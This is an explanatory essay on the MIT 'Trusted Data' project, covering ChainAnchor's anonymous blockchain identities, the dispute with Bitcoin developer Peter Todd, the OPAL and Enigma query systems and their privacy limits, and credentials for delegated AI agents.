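# "Trusted Data" and the identity and blockchain work of Alex Pentland and Thomas Hardjono

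## The book and the problem it addresses

*Trusted Data: A New Framework for Identity and Data Sharing* (2019) is a collection of essays about how people, companies and governments could learn from one another's data without handing over copies. Thomas Hardjono, David Shrier and Alex "Sandy" Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) edited it. They propose an Internet of Trusted Data, a network where people could prove who they are, data would stay with its current holders, and an auditor could check afterwards what anyone had done with the data.

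### Editors and editions

Pentland is a computer scientist with posts in MIT's Media Lab, engineering school and business school. He directs MIT Connection Science, which *Toward a Trusted Framework for Identity and Data Sharing* (Irving Wladawsky-Berger, 2016) described as a recently established research initiative. In 2016 Hardjono was its chief technology officer and Shrier its managing director. Shrier has since become a professor of practice at Imperial College Business School in London, according to MIT Press.

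The first edition, "Trust::Data", came out in autumn 2016. It is slightly unclear who published it. Wladawsky-Berger, a fellow of the initiative who co-wrote the opening chapter, credited MIT Connection Science. The online-course company GetSmarter, which distributed that chapter in *Towards the Internet of Trusted Data* (2016), sent readers to Visionary Future, Shrier's venture studio, for the whole book. Either way, the book seems to have come from the editors' own organisations.

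The revised and expanded *Trusted Data*, which MIT Press published on 12 November 2019, has thirteen chapters in three parts, plus two appendices. The part on architecture contains the identity scheme and Open Algorithms (OPAL), a method for sending approved questions to data. The policy part covers data ownership, markets in personal data and the humanitarian use of phone records. The last part, "Current", covers fairness in algorithmic decisions, AI tools that make personal data useful to consumers, the measurement of social capital, and a proposed digital currency, Tradecoin. One appendix shares its title, "Personal Data: The Emergence of a New Asset Class", with a report by the World Economic Forum (2011).

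The core of the argument is older than most of these chapters. It goes back to a one-day workshop in the summer of 2016.

### The workshop and its diagnosis

In February 2016 President Obama set up the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, a twelve-member panel required to report by the start of December. Pentland and Wladawsky-Berger spoke at its New York hearing in May. On 11 July MIT Connection Science held a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work out a fuller proposal. In August Pentland, Shrier and colleagues sent the Commission the result, *Towards an Internet of Trusted Data* (2016). Nearly the same text became the first chapter of "Trust::Data".

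Pentland and colleagues wrote above the executive summary that the recommendations came from a meeting with senior executives from AT&T, IBM, MasterCard, Qualcomm and the US Departments of the Treasury and Commerce. But of the fifteen people on the attendance list, six were from MIT and five from IBM, and three of the IBM five had "blockchain" in their job titles (a blockchain is the kind of shared record that underlies Bitcoin). AT&T, MasterCard, Qualcomm and the Treasury had one person each. The only apparent link to Commerce was Cameron Kerry, a former acting secretary of the department who was by then a visiting scholar at MIT. Nobody on the list represented a consumer or civil-liberties group. The "growing consensus" that Pentland and colleagues reported was therefore largely among people who were building the technology.

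The authors started with identity. People do business online, but proving who they are still depends on paper documents and face-to-face checks that work poorly there. The authors blamed this for fraud against banks, insurers, tax offices, and even Uber and Airbnb. Companies and agencies also keep their records in separate and largely incompatible systems. Each system has central administrators, whom the authors considered the weakest link in cybersecurity because a single exploit by an insider or an outside attacker can bring down the whole system. They did not think firewalls and attack detection could keep these systems secure in the long run.

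Merging incompatible systems would solve the incompatibility and make the data more useful, but Pentland and colleagues recognized that pooled data are usually less secure, because separation gives some protection. In much of their proposal, they try to get the usefulness of pooling while keeping the data apart.

They also raised the objection that they might be swapping known risks for unknown ones. They answered that existing systems were failing badly enough to make a new approach necessary. That is a decent reason to try alternatives, but it doesn't show that these particular alternatives are safer.

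### Four remedies

The proposal has four components, and robust digital identity comes first because the others depend on it. Everyone would have unforgeable credentials that work everywhere. Each person would use a private core identity to derive separate personas for work, health care or dealings with the government, each with access to different data. In their summary, the authors called this "technically straightforward" and said that mobile operators already offered the basics. They later wrote that existing business models, legal instruments and technical implementations were all insufficient for it, and that an architecture was missing. The second description looks more accurate, given how many new mechanisms they went on to specify.

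Pentland and colleagues proposed replacing the all-powerful administrator with distributed trust authorities, which spread authority over many trusted parties so that an attacker who compromised a few of them could not take over the system. They compared this to the rule that no single person can launch nuclear missiles, and pointed to blockchains as evidence that the approach works around the world, even in very hostile conditions.

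Under distributed safe computation, an analyst would send a question to the database and get back an answer, while the raw data stayed behind its existing firewall. The authors saw OPAL as the version that institutions could deploy quickly, and Enigma, an MIT design for computing on encrypted data, as the long-term goal.

Universal access is the most political of the four. The authors wanted the US government to give every citizen a secure personal data store, like a digital post office box. To get people to use it, the government would make benefits, tax transfers and official enquiries available through it. The authors said the US Post Office had long had plans for such mailboxes.

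Pentland and colleagues were fairly open about what they had not settled, including the fear of a "Big Brother" government, the question of who would pay, and the position of undocumented residents, whom a federal identity system might not recognise. They also didn't choose between a government scheme like Estonia's, an industry one like the registries for internet domain names, and a non-profit body. This is a major gap because their main criticism is of concentrated authority.

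### Blockchains and keys

Both the identity scheme and the distributed authorities rely on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with many computers each keeping a copy. New entries are added in batches called blocks, and each block includes a short numerical fingerprint of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint of its block changes and no longer matches the value in the next block, so anyone with a copy can see the mismatch. To replace the old record, that person would have to redo every later block and then get the rest of the network to accept the new version.

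Blockchain networks differ in who may take part. Anyone can join Bitcoin, where computers compete to add the next block by doing expensive calculations, and the expense deters cheating. A permissioned blockchain admits only approved members, such as a group of banks, so it can use voting procedures that need less computation to decide what goes into the record. But someone has to decide who gets in, which restores a little of the central authority that Bitcoin avoids.

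Users act on a blockchain with a key pair, two very long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret, uses it to digitally sign transactions, and can give the public key to anyone. Someone who has only the public key can check a signature but can't produce one, because working out the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computing. On many blockchains the public key, or a shortened form of it, is also the account name.

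A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the transaction, but not who that person is. A thief with a stolen key can sign as well as the owner can. A blockchain also doesn't check whether an entry was true when it was recorded. So the success of cryptocurrencies is good evidence that a distributed record can resist tampering, but much weaker evidence that everything around the record is secure. This is why Pentland and colleagues wanted a layer of verified identity on top of the blockchain.

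### The New Deal on Data

The moral basis of the project dates from *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, a chapter Pentland wrote for the World Economic Forum's 2009 annual report on information technology. Most of the chapter is about what phone records can reveal. Location data from drivers' phones could predict traffic jams hours ahead, and calling patterns in the United Kingdom correlated with local deprivation. Pentland was enthusiastic about these uses but also worried, and warned that the same tools could make Orwell's all-controlling state a reality.

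His response was a "new deal on data", and its first step was to give people ownership of data about themselves. He took the meaning of ownership from English common law, which divides it into rights of possession, use and disposal. The right of possession means that a company should act like a Swiss bank, holding your data in an account that you can empty whenever you like. The right of use means that a company needs your consent for every use, and should explain the uses in plain language and regularly remind you that you can leave. The right of disposal means that you may destroy your data or take them elsewhere. Pentland added a principle that is in tension with these rights, which is that policy should encourage pooling huge amounts of anonymous data for the common good, for instance to spot outbreaks of disease.

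The property analogy is easy to grasp, but it doesn't fit data in every respect. If you empty a bank account, the bank no longer has the money, but a company that returns your data may still have a copy or a statistical model built from it. A phone call produces a record about two people, and the three rights don't specify which of them may delete it. European law has mostly taken a different approach. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people rights to see, erase and move their data without treating it as property.

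The pooling principle also has a weakness, because it relies on anonymity. By 2016 Pentland and colleagues were warning that someone could work out who was in a database by combining several answers from it. They later insisted that raw data should never leave the repository, which makes sense as a repair to the 2009 plan.

It is hard to say how much the New Deal influenced policy. Pentland has written that he persuaded the World Economic Forum to begin a multi-year conversation on the subject with companies and regulators. The privacy association IAPP reported in *Privacy Challenges Eased When Users Are in Control* (2012) that he credited the Forum's sessions with leading to a US consumer privacy bill of rights and to a declaration on data ownership by the EU's justice commissioner. Because this is Pentland's account of his own influence, it should probably count for less than an outsider's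 would.

### The Living Lab and the Commission's response

Because their components had not run together at scale, Pentland and colleagues asked the US government to establish a "Living Lab", a real deployment among ordinary users. It would start with 10,000 people, grow to more than 100,000 and then pass a million, expanding from a neighbourhood to a town to a midsize city. They also suggested starting instead with a federal department or a group such as veterans. They listed Boulder, Austin, Rochester, Hartford and Boston among the possible sites. They gave no cost for the Lab, but mentioned a Department of Transportation competition with a $50 million prize as a possible model.

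The Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity published its *Report on Securing and Growing the Digital Economy* on 1 December 2016. Its 16 recommendations and 53 action items do not include a Living Lab, personal data stores, OPAL or Enigma. Blockchain appears once, as a possible subject for a prize competition. The Commission had reason to be receptive, since its vice chair, Samuel Palmisano, was a retired chief executive of IBM, and MasterCard's chief executive, Ajay Banga, was a member. But it had many other ideas to consider. It received more than 130 responses to its public call for ideas and counted over 1,100 separate recommendations in them.

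The two documents are most similar on identity. The Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity wanted all federal online services to citizens to use strong authentication, meaning better proof of identity than a password. It also wanted government agencies to confirm facts about people's identities for the wider market, and it set a goal of no major breaches through stolen identities by 2021. It would be wrong to credit MIT with these proposals.

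The Commission built openly on the National Strategy for Trusted Identities in Cyberspace, a 2011 federal programme that Pentland and colleagues had also cited, so the overlap more likely reflects a common source. On network operations, however, the Commission favoured centralisation and proposed moving all civilian agencies onto one consolidated network under a single agency. That plan shows little sign of the MIT group's distrust of central administrators, although sharing a network is different from sharing authority over identities.

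The next month, Wladawsky-Berger summarised the Commission's recommendations in a blog post, *Securing and Growing the Digital Economy* (2017). He mentioned that he had appeared at the New York hearing but did not claim credit for the outcome.

### Reception of the book

The book has drawn little public comment, though the trade press gave the first edition some attention. eWeek's *MIT Helping to Define New Model to Restore Trust in Cyber-Security* (2017) covered a keynote in which Shrier presented the book's ideas at a security conference in Toronto. He gave the example of a car loan, for which a bank needs the answer to a question about the applicant but not the applicant's full records. eWeek described the framework as a work in progress.

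Reviews of the 2019 edition are scarce. In April 2026, *Trusted Data* had three ratings on Goodreads (a five, a four and a three) and no written reviews. Pentland and Hardjono returned to data ownership and digital transactions in *Building the New Economy* (2021), written with the financial mathematician Alexander Lipton.

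## Anonymous but verifiable identities

Identity was the first of the four remedies in the 2016 submission, and Hardjono and Pentland designed a fairly complete system for part of it. They wanted people to be able to prove to a stranger that a reputable institution had checked their identity, without revealing who they were.

### The five-step model

The model that Pentland and colleagues proposed starts with an identity that a bank, government agency or similar institution has already verified. A provider then uses a privacy-preserving algorithm to convert this identity into a private core identity, which inherits the institution's credibility. The person derives personas from the core identity, then uses them to derive anonymous transaction identities that carry only the attributes a particular transaction requires. Finally, the other party to the transaction, known as the relying party,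 checks that the transaction identity comes from a trustworthy source without learning whose it is.

The fifth step is a legal trust framework, a certification programme backed by contracts. It lets organisations rely on one another's identity checks and sets out who is liable if a provider is negligent or leaks data. Bitcoin's supporters often call it "trustless" because users don't need to trust any particular participant. In the workshop slides *Identity, Trust & Data*, Hardjono and Pentland (2016) objected that trustless is not the same as trustworthy, and that people still need legal rules to deal with exceptions.

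The model needs two new kinds of company. A Core-Identity Provider turns the existing identity into the core identity. A Transaction-Identity Provider issues transaction identities, or lets users issue their own, and answers relying parties' questions about them. Pentland and colleagues were inconsistent about who sees the core identity. They wrote that it remains private to its owner, but also that the first provider supplies it to the second. A company holding everyone's core identities would be the kind of concentrated target they had complained about.

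The model differs from self-sovereign identity because it begins with an institution's approval. In self-sovereign identity, people create their own identifiers and hold their own credentials, and no company or government can take the identifiers away. Hardjono and Pentland argued in *On Privacy-Preserving Identity within Future Blockchain Systems* (2016) that self-generated keys don't scale. Users of the email encryption program PGP, for example, have to hand their keys to friends in person or hold "key signing parties", because a key alone doesn't identify its owner. Hardjono and Pentland also thought Bitcoin users were wrong to equate anonymity with independence from any authority.

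In practice the two approaches are closer than this suggests. Someone with a self-sovereign identifier still needs a credible institution to sign the claim that they are a doctor or over 18. Sovrin, probably the best-known self-sovereign project, combined anonymous credentials with a permissioned blockchain, according to *Sovrin digital identities in the blockchain era*, and ChainAnchor uses much the same components. The approaches differ more for people whom no institution will vouch for, because they can create a self-sovereign identifier but can't begin the MIT process.

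### Alice joins a blockchain

ChainAnchor applies the model to a permissioned blockchain that competing companies share. The companies want to know that every participant is an approved member, but they don't want rivals to infer their plans from their transactions. The design in Hardjono and Pentland (2019), in *Verifiable Anonymous Identities and Access Control in Permissioned Blockchains*, a paper they first circulated in 2016, works as follows for a user called Alice:

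1. Alice logs in to the Permissions Issuer under her real name and asks to join. The group's owner approves her.
2. The Issuer gives her the group's public key. She checks that it is well formed, chooses a secret number, and sends the Issuer a blinded (mathematically disguised) version of the secret.
3. The Issuer uses its private key to compute several numbers from the blinded secret and returns them. Alice combines them with her secret to make a membership key that only she has.
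4. Alice contacts a separate organisation, the Permissions Verifier, without giving a name. The Verifier sends a random challenge, and she responds with a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a membership key.
5. She generates a transaction key pair and sends the public half to the Verifier over an encrypted channel. The Verifier adds it to a permissions database.
6. Alice signs transactions with the private half. The consensus nodes, which are the computers that add entries to the blockchain, look up her public key in the database and drop any transaction whose key isn't there.

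The Verifier can also give her an anonymous internet address, such as anon123@idp-verifier.com, to use outside the blockchain.

A dishonest node might accept transactions from unlisted keys, so Hardjono and Pentland have the Issuer and Verifier check transactions as well. They leave open how much the Issuer's and Verifier's votes should count relative to those of ordinary nodes. A group may have several Verifiers but only one Issuer, which gives one organisation a lot of authority even though the project set out to distribute it.

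### The membership key

The cryptographic scheme is Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Brickell and Li designed at Intel so that a security chip could prove it was genuine without revealing which chip it was (*Enhanced Privacy ID*, 2007). The group's public key includes three numbers, $R$, $S$ and $Z$, and a large number $N$, which is the product of two primes that only the Issuer knows. The arithmetic is modulo $N$, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $N$.

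Alice chooses her secret $f$ and a random blinding number $v'$, and sends the Issuer

$$U = R^f S^{v'} \pmod N.$$

Because of $v'$, the value $U$ tells the Issuer practically nothing about $f$. The Issuer picks a random number $v''$ and a random prime $e$, and finds the number $A$ for which

$$A^e U S^{v''} = Z \pmod N.$$

To find $A$, the Issuer has to take an $e$-th root modulo $N$. This is easy with the two secret primes and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible without them, so nobody else can create members. The Issuer sends Alice $A$, $e$ and $v''$. Substituting her expression for $U$ gives

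$$A^e R^f S^{v'} S^{v''} = A^e R^f S^{v' + v''} = Z \pmod N.$$

Setting $v = v' + v''$ gives Alice a membership key made of four numbers that satisfy $A^e R^f S^v = Z \pmod N$.

The appendix to the ChainAnchor paper gives the issuing equation modulo $p$ and the membership equation modulo $N$. The derivation doesn't work with two moduli, and Brickell and Li use $N$ in both places, so the $p$ is almost certainly a misprint. Using $p$ would also break the scheme by letting anyone make their own membership key, since $p$ is a published prime and roots modulo a known prime are easy to compute.

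Alice must now convince the Verifier that she knows four such numbers without revealing them. The method is easier to follow for one number. She picks a random base $B$ and computes $K = B^f \pmod p$, which is where $p$ does belong. She also picks a random $r$ and computes $B^r$. She puts $B^r$, the Verifier's challenge and some public values through a hash function, which scrambles them into a number $c$, and then computes $s = r + cf$. The Verifier receives $B$, $K$, $c$ and $s$ and calculates

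$$B^s K^{-c} = B^{r + cf} B^{-cf} = B^r \pmod p.$$

The proof is valid if hashing this result with the same values gives $c$ again. Someone who didn't know $f$ would have to commit to $B^r$ before learning $c$, and then couldn't find an $s$ that fits. The random $r$ keeps $s$ from revealing $f$.

The full proof covers all the secret numbers together and shows that the same $f$ appears in $K$ and in the membership equation. It also disguises $A$ by multiplying it by a random factor, because the Issuer computed $A$ and would otherwise recognise it when Alice showed it. Blinding $f$, to which Hardjono and Pentland attributed Alice's anonymity towards the Issuer, is therefore not enough by itself.

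### Two keys with one owner

When Alice wants another transaction key, she runs the proof again with a new random base. The Verifier now has two pairs, $(B_1, B_1^f)$ and $(B_2, B_2^f)$. Deciding whether both contain the same $f$ is a version of the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve for numbers this large. Alice also generates the transaction keys independently, so they are mathematically unrelated. The Verifier therefore can't tell whether the keys belong to one member or several.

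This depends on the base being random. If the base were derived from the Verifier's name, which EPID also allows, $K$ would be the same every time and would link all of Alice's keys.

If a regulator questions a transaction, Alice can show that she owns the key behind it, for instance by signing a message with the private half, and her other keys stay unlinked. But she must keep $f$ secret, because anyone who has it can compute $B^f$ for each old proof and pick out hers. Brickell and Li use this property to block membership keys that thieves have published. A court could therefore recover all of Alice's registrations if it forced her to disclose $f$ and the Verifier had kept the proofs.

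Information can also leak in ways the algebra doesn't prevent. The database records when each proof finished, so two keys that appear a minute apart may well have the same owner, and payments between Alice's own keys could expose her too. Her anonymity also makes it hard to expel her. The Issuer can stop her from making new proofs, but nobody knows which existing keys are hers to delete. The Verifier could require every key-holder to prove membership again from time to time, though this would be less convenient.

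### The dispute over Bitcoin

On 21 April 2016 Peter Todd, a developer who worked on Bitcoin's main software, accused the ChainAnchor project of planning to close Bitcoin to anyone who hadn't registered a real identity. He said the project would first set up an opt-in register, then offer miners (the operators who add blocks to Bitcoin's blockchain) "bribes" to process only registered users' transactions, and finally eliminate miners who refused.

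Todd had obtained a preliminary paper and slides bearing the names of Hardjono, Pentland and Ned Smith of Intel. The paper was from January, according to Brave New Coin's *Core Bitcoin developer claims ChainAnchor plans to bribe Bitcoin miners*, and placed the identity layer above either a private blockchain or "the public Blockchain in Bitcoin". One version, a "semi-permissioned overlay", would carry members' transactions on Bitcoin's existing chain without other computers detecting this. Miners would receive "a further additional payment" for a block "consisting only of permissioned-transactions", on top of the usual new coins and fees. They would first have to prove their own membership, partly so that the group's owner could pay them.

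These passages support the middle part of Todd's charge, because a miner who earns a bonus for including only members' transactions is being paid to leave out everyone else's. Todd also argued, reasonably, that a register of compliant addresses doesn't require excluding other transactions, since a database can track those addresses whatever else is in the block.

The evidence for the final stage is much weaker. Todd acknowledged that the elimination of unregistered miners was not in the paper or slides. He had heard about it from unnamed people who said the project had approached them for money or partnerships. They also alleged that prominent Bitcoin figures were involved, and that the group was considering a premium for miners who built on compliant blocks. Todd himself suggested further tactics, such as denial-of-service attacks, but presented these as an exercise in imagining what an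 attacker could do.

MIT's explanation changed over the following days. Its spokesperson first told CoinDesk, in *MIT Responds to Bitcoin Developer Concerns Over 'ChainAnchor'* (2016), that the project was "simply not relevant to the bitcoin discussion", and pointed to the 17 April version, which concerned permissioned blockchains. Shrier wrote on Reddit that the group had never intended ChainAnchor for Bitcoin. When Bitcoin Magazine asked him about the overlay passage for *The Real Story Behind the MIT ChainAnchor Project for Bitcoin*, he said that the group had explored the idea for the sake of rigour, that he thought it was a bad idea, and that the system was not designed that way. He also denied Todd's suggestion that non-disclosure agreements were stopping the sources from speaking.

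Hardjono gave Bitcoin Magazine an economic reason for dropping the overlay. A miner would have to wait for compliant transactions and would lose money while competitors kept mining ordinary ones. Todd replied that the bribes would start only after exchanges had joined and brought in enough volume. Hardjono's argument also seems weaker than he suggested, because a Bitcoin miner can mine a nearly empty block instead of waiting. The miner would lose only the fees from the excluded transactions, which in 2016 were small compared with the new coins, and a large enough bonus could have covered them.

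The evidence is very thin, but the most likely account is that the group considered paying Bitcoin miners, dropped the idea, and then understated how far it had gone. Todd told CoinDesk that his criticism might matter less if the system was for permissioned networks. He later wrote in *Dev Report* that a May question-and-answer session at MIT had turned up more information, but he didn't include any of it there.

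### Could the operators unmask Alice?

Todd also claimed that EPID has a "backdoor" through which the Verifier can use a private key to find out who made a proof. He argued that the Issuer and Verifier could secretly identify any user by combining their records, and that a hacker who broke into both could do the same.

This is wrong as a description of EPID. The Verifier checks proofs with the group's public key and has no private key that reveals who made them. Many other group signature schemes give a manager this power, which may explain the confusion, but Brickell and Li deliberately left it out. They wrote that a user who isn't on a revocation list can be sure that nobody, including the issuer, can trace them. If the operators set the system up honestly, a later hacker would find no link between Alice's name and her keys, except what could be inferred from the timestamps.

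But the January draft itself contained a warning that the Issuer and Verifier must not collude. Leung, Chen and Mitchell (2007), in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, examined how such collusion could identify users in the scheme that EPID extends. The issuer gives each user a different public key, and the verifier identifies the user from the key that fits the proof. Leung and colleagues argued that targeting many people this way would be easy to detect, since an honest verifier or anyone checking a public directory would notice all the extra keys. Targeting one person takes only two keys and is much harder to spot.

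The attack presumably also works against ChainAnchor, and the design may make it easier. In Brickell and Li's scheme, the issuer publishes the group key. In ChainAnchor, the Issuer sends it privately to the Verifier and to each member, so Alice can check that her copy is well formed but not that everyone else has the same one. An easy fix would be to publish the key where all members could compare it with their own copies. So Todd was wrong about a built-in backdoor, but right that Alice's privacy depends partly on the operators' honesty.

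### Credentials for AI agents

In January 2025, Hardjono and Pentland, with six co-authors, returned to the problem of proving authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) deals with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, such as booking a holiday, with little supervision. An airline needs to know whether an agent acts for Alice and what she has allowed it to do. Alice could paste her card number and a budget into the agent's instructions, but then only the agent's reliability would protect her money.

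They build on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a calendar app read your bookings from another service, and OpenID Connect, an extension that handles logging in. The design uses three digital tokens:

- The user's ID token represents Alice and is the same as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for Alice. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens and can include limits on the task, an expiry time and a way to revoke it.

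Alice logs in to an OpenID provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. She then issues the delegation token. The airline can check the login, the registration and the token before accepting an order. Alice could also give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, like the personas of 2016.

South and colleagues wanted ordinary software to limit what the agent could access, rather than relying on the agent to obey its instructions. Alice might write that the agent may edit one project's folders but not the financial ones. A language model would translate this into a formal access rule, which the software would enforce once she approved it. The agent then could not open a forbidden folder even if an attacker tricked it. The translation is the weak point, since the model may misread her instruction and she may approve the rule without noticing. South and colleagues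 left testing this step to future work.

The design is easier to deploy than ChainAnchor but much less private. The OpenID provider handles every login, so it can track which services Alice's agents use. South and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using either a different pseudonym for each service or verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that users hold themselves and can disclose in part.

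Digital identity wallets use credentials of this kind, and EU rules require member states to offer a wallet around the end of 2026. The EU wallet's main formats, as specified in 2025, let people reveal a single fact, such as being over 18. But a credential carries the same issuer signature each time its owner shows it, so websites can link the uses. Issuing batches of single-use credentials reduces this problem, but an issuer and a website can still link uses by comparing their records, which EPID-style proofs would prevent.

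Companies have since adopted similar ideas about delegation. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking the authority of people and agents, cites work on agent credentials that matches the 2025 design. It also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. OpenAI and Stripe also have a standard for agent checkout. Payment companies had their own reasons to want proof that a customer had authorised a purchase, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the MIT group influenced them.

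## Sending questions to the data

ChainAnchor lets a company verify that a stranger is an approved member, but many useful questions concern thousands of people. A health ministry, for instance, may want to know how many people travel each week from a region with malaria to one without it. A phone operator's records contain the answer, but the operator can't simply hand over the movements of millions of customers. Under Open Algorithms (OPAL), the ministry would choose a program, and the operator would run it and return only the totals.

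### The rules

Pentland and colleagues set out the basic rules in 2016, and Hardjono and Pentland (2017), in *Open Algorithms for Identity Federation*, added detail:

- The algorithm moves to the data. Whoever holds the data (the "repository") runs the algorithm on its own computers, and the raw data never leave.
- Experts study each algorithm before anyone uses it, looking for privacy violations, bias and discrimination. The members of the sharing network then publish the ones they approve.
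- The repository gets explicit consent from the people whose data it includes. It should tell them which algorithm will run on which data, and what kind of result to expect.
- Only "safe answers" leave the repository. This usually means totals or averages, and the repository can always refuse to answer.
- Everyone involved logs the requests and responses, and people can see how the network has used their data.

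The 2016 plan also called for encrypting data at all times, even during computation, and for paying participants. Hardjono and Pentland thought users should be paid too, even if it was less than a penny. They warned that a vetted algorithm can still give a bad result, because the result depends more on the data. Phone records, for example, omit people without phones.

The idea of safe answers comes from *openPDS*, earlier MIT work on personal data stores by de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues. In that design, an app sends a question to a person's data store and receives the answer, not the underlying location history or call logs. Hardjono and Pentland wanted OPAL networks to accept these stores as repositories alongside company databases.

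### One query from start to finish

The ministry's query would go roughly as follows:

1. The ministry proves its identity, obtains an authorization token, and picks an algorithm from the published list. The network has signed each algorithm, so anyone can check that a copy is the approved version.
2. The ministry signs its request and sends it to a broker, possibly with a payment.
3. The broker forwards the request to the relevant repositories, here two phone operators.
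4. Each operator checks the request and either runs the algorithm behind its firewall or declines, because the answer might expose someone or the payment is too low.
5. The operators return their totals. The broker may filter them further before passing them on.
6. The ministry and each operator separately hash their logs of the exchange and write the resulting fingerprints to a blockchain.

Matching fingerprints show that both sides recorded the same question and answer. The logs themselves stay off the blockchain, which saves space and keeps them private. But a match doesn't prove that the operator ran the algorithm correctly or used genuine data, and the two parties could collude to leave a query out of both logs.

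### Four phases

Pentland and colleagues planned to build this system in stages. In phase one, each repository would hold one kind of data, such as GPS locations, and accept only questions built into its software. Phase two would add the vetted algorithms, written in Python or a restricted form of the database language SQL.

In phase three, several repositories would answer a question together through secure multiparty computation, without seeing one another's data. Suppose three hospitals have 120, 75 and 205 patients with a rare disease and want to know only the total. They agree to keep just the last three digits of every sum. Each hospital splits its count into three pieces, two of them random and the third chosen so that the pieces add up to the count. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

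| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's pieces | 431 | 902 | 787 | 120 |
| Hospital B's pieces | 256 | 618 | 201 | 75 |
| Hospital C's pieces | 940 | 077 | 188 | 205 |
| Announced subtotal | 627 | 597 | 176 | 400 |

Each hospital adds the pieces it holds and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 1,400, so the answer is 400. Hospital B has seen only one piece of A's count, 902, and that number was equally likely whatever the count was. But if B and C work together, they can subtract their own counts from 400 and get A's 120. Cryptography can't prevent this, because they need only the answer and their own counts.

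Phase three would start with about three repositories and simple preset queries. Each repository would keep its records unencrypted on disk, so an intruder who got into hospital A's server could read all the records there. Pentland and colleagues chose this so they could concentrate on the speed of the joint computation, but it breaks their own rule that data should always be encrypted.

Phase four would fix this by splitting the stored data too. A repository would scatter the pieces of each record across many computers and keep only a list of their locations. Other computers would collect the pieces they needed and translate each query into additions and multiplications. This design is close to Enigma, the long-term goal that OPAL was a step toward.

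### How Enigma was meant to work

Zyskind, Nathan and Pentland (2015), in *Enigma*, proposed a public network of computers that would calculate with data none of them could read. Their storage method was Shamir's secret sharing, which still works when some computers are offline. To share a secret $s$, its owner picks random numbers $a_1, \dots, a_t$, forms the polynomial

$$q(x) = s + a_1x + \dots + a_tx^t,$$

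and gives computer number $i$ the value $q(i)$. Any $t+1$ of these values determine the polynomial, and therefore $s = q(0)$, while $t$ values reveal nothing about it. With $t = 1$ the polynomial is a straight line. Two points fix the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible $s$.

The computers can add two secrets without communicating, because if each computer adds its shares of the two, the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder because multiplying two polynomials of degree $t$ gives one of degree $2t$, which takes $2t+1$ shares to recover. The method therefore needs an honest majority, and the computers have to exchange new shares to bring the degree back down. If every computer messages every other, each multiplication takes 90 messages among ten computers and almost a million among a thousand.

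Zyskind and colleagues wanted to avoid this by giving each computation to a random subset of the network and organising the work in small nested groups. They calculated that the number of messages would then grow in proportion to the number of computers rather than to its square. Their evidence was a simulation, which is weak evidence of how a real network would perform.

The blockchain would record who could use which data, where the pieces were, and proofs that the computers had calculated correctly. It would not store the private data or do the private calculations. It would also manage security deposits, so that a computer that gave a false result or quit early would lose its deposit to the honest ones. The deposits would protect privacy much less, because a dishonest majority could pool its shares and read the data while still returning correct results, and the blockchain would show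 nothing unusual.

### How safe is a safe answer?

Even if Enigma worked perfectly, its answers could still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a hospital only answers questions about groups of at least 100 patients. An analyst asks how many nights its 200 diabetes patients spent there last year, and the answer is 1,340. She then asks for the total for diabetes patients born on any date except 3 May 1961, and gets 1,317. If she knows that her neighbour is the only one of these patients born that day, she can work out that he spent 23 nights in hospital.

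Pentland and colleagues intended safe answers to prevent this, but vetting each algorithm separately isn't enough, because here the same harmless algorithm produced both totals.

One defence is to add random noise to each of the hospital's answers. If each answer were typically off by about 30 nights, the difference between two answers would typically be off by about 42, which would hide the neighbour's 23. The total of 1,340 would be off by only about 2%, but for a ward with 20 patients and 134 nights, the same noise would be an error of more than 20%. Noise therefore distorts statistics about small groups the most, and local planners often need those statistics.

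The analyst could also ask the same question repeatedly. If the hospital added fresh noise every time, averaging 100 answers would cut the typical error from 30 nights to 3. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical approach, limits how much anyone can learn from all the answers combined. In its simplest form, answering ten times as many questions with the same protection requires ten times as much noise in each answer.

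Capping the number of queries is another option, but an analyst can get around a cap by using several accounts. The 2016 plan might have made this easier, because it proposed protecting the people who ask questions with unlinkable transaction identities. An audit could reveal a suspicious pattern of questions, though usually only after the answers had been sent.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who contributed to the book and helped build OPAL, has done some of the best-known work on breaking query systems. In 2019 he and four co-authors attacked Diffix, a commercial system that tried to stop attackers from averaging out the noise by tying it to the question. In *When the Signal Is in the Noise*, they inferred a private attribute of most people in four real datasets with more than 93% accuracy, using a median of about 300 queries per person. His group has since automated the search for attacks.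 Its *QueryCheetah* (2024) found stronger attacks than earlier methods and ran 18 times faster than the best previous automated method. Such a tool can be used by attackers as well as by developers testing their own systems.

This makes one of the OPAL team's claims look too strong. De Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda wrote in *OPAL* (November 2017) that the platform's mechanisms "ensure that information about individual persons cannot be extracted". The claim was more plausible for the pilots than for query systems in general, because a user who can choose from only a few algorithms has few ways to get two totals that differ by one person. But the protection then comes largely from restricting the questions, which also makes the system less useful.

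### The pilots in Senegal and Colombia

In 2017 OPAL started pilots in Senegal with the mobile operator Sonatel, a subsidiary of Orange, and in Colombia with the operator Telefónica. Both pilots included the national statistics office. The *OPAL Case Study* by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (GPSDD) records a seed grant of $250,000 from GPSDD and the World Bank, followed by €1.5 million from the French development agency.

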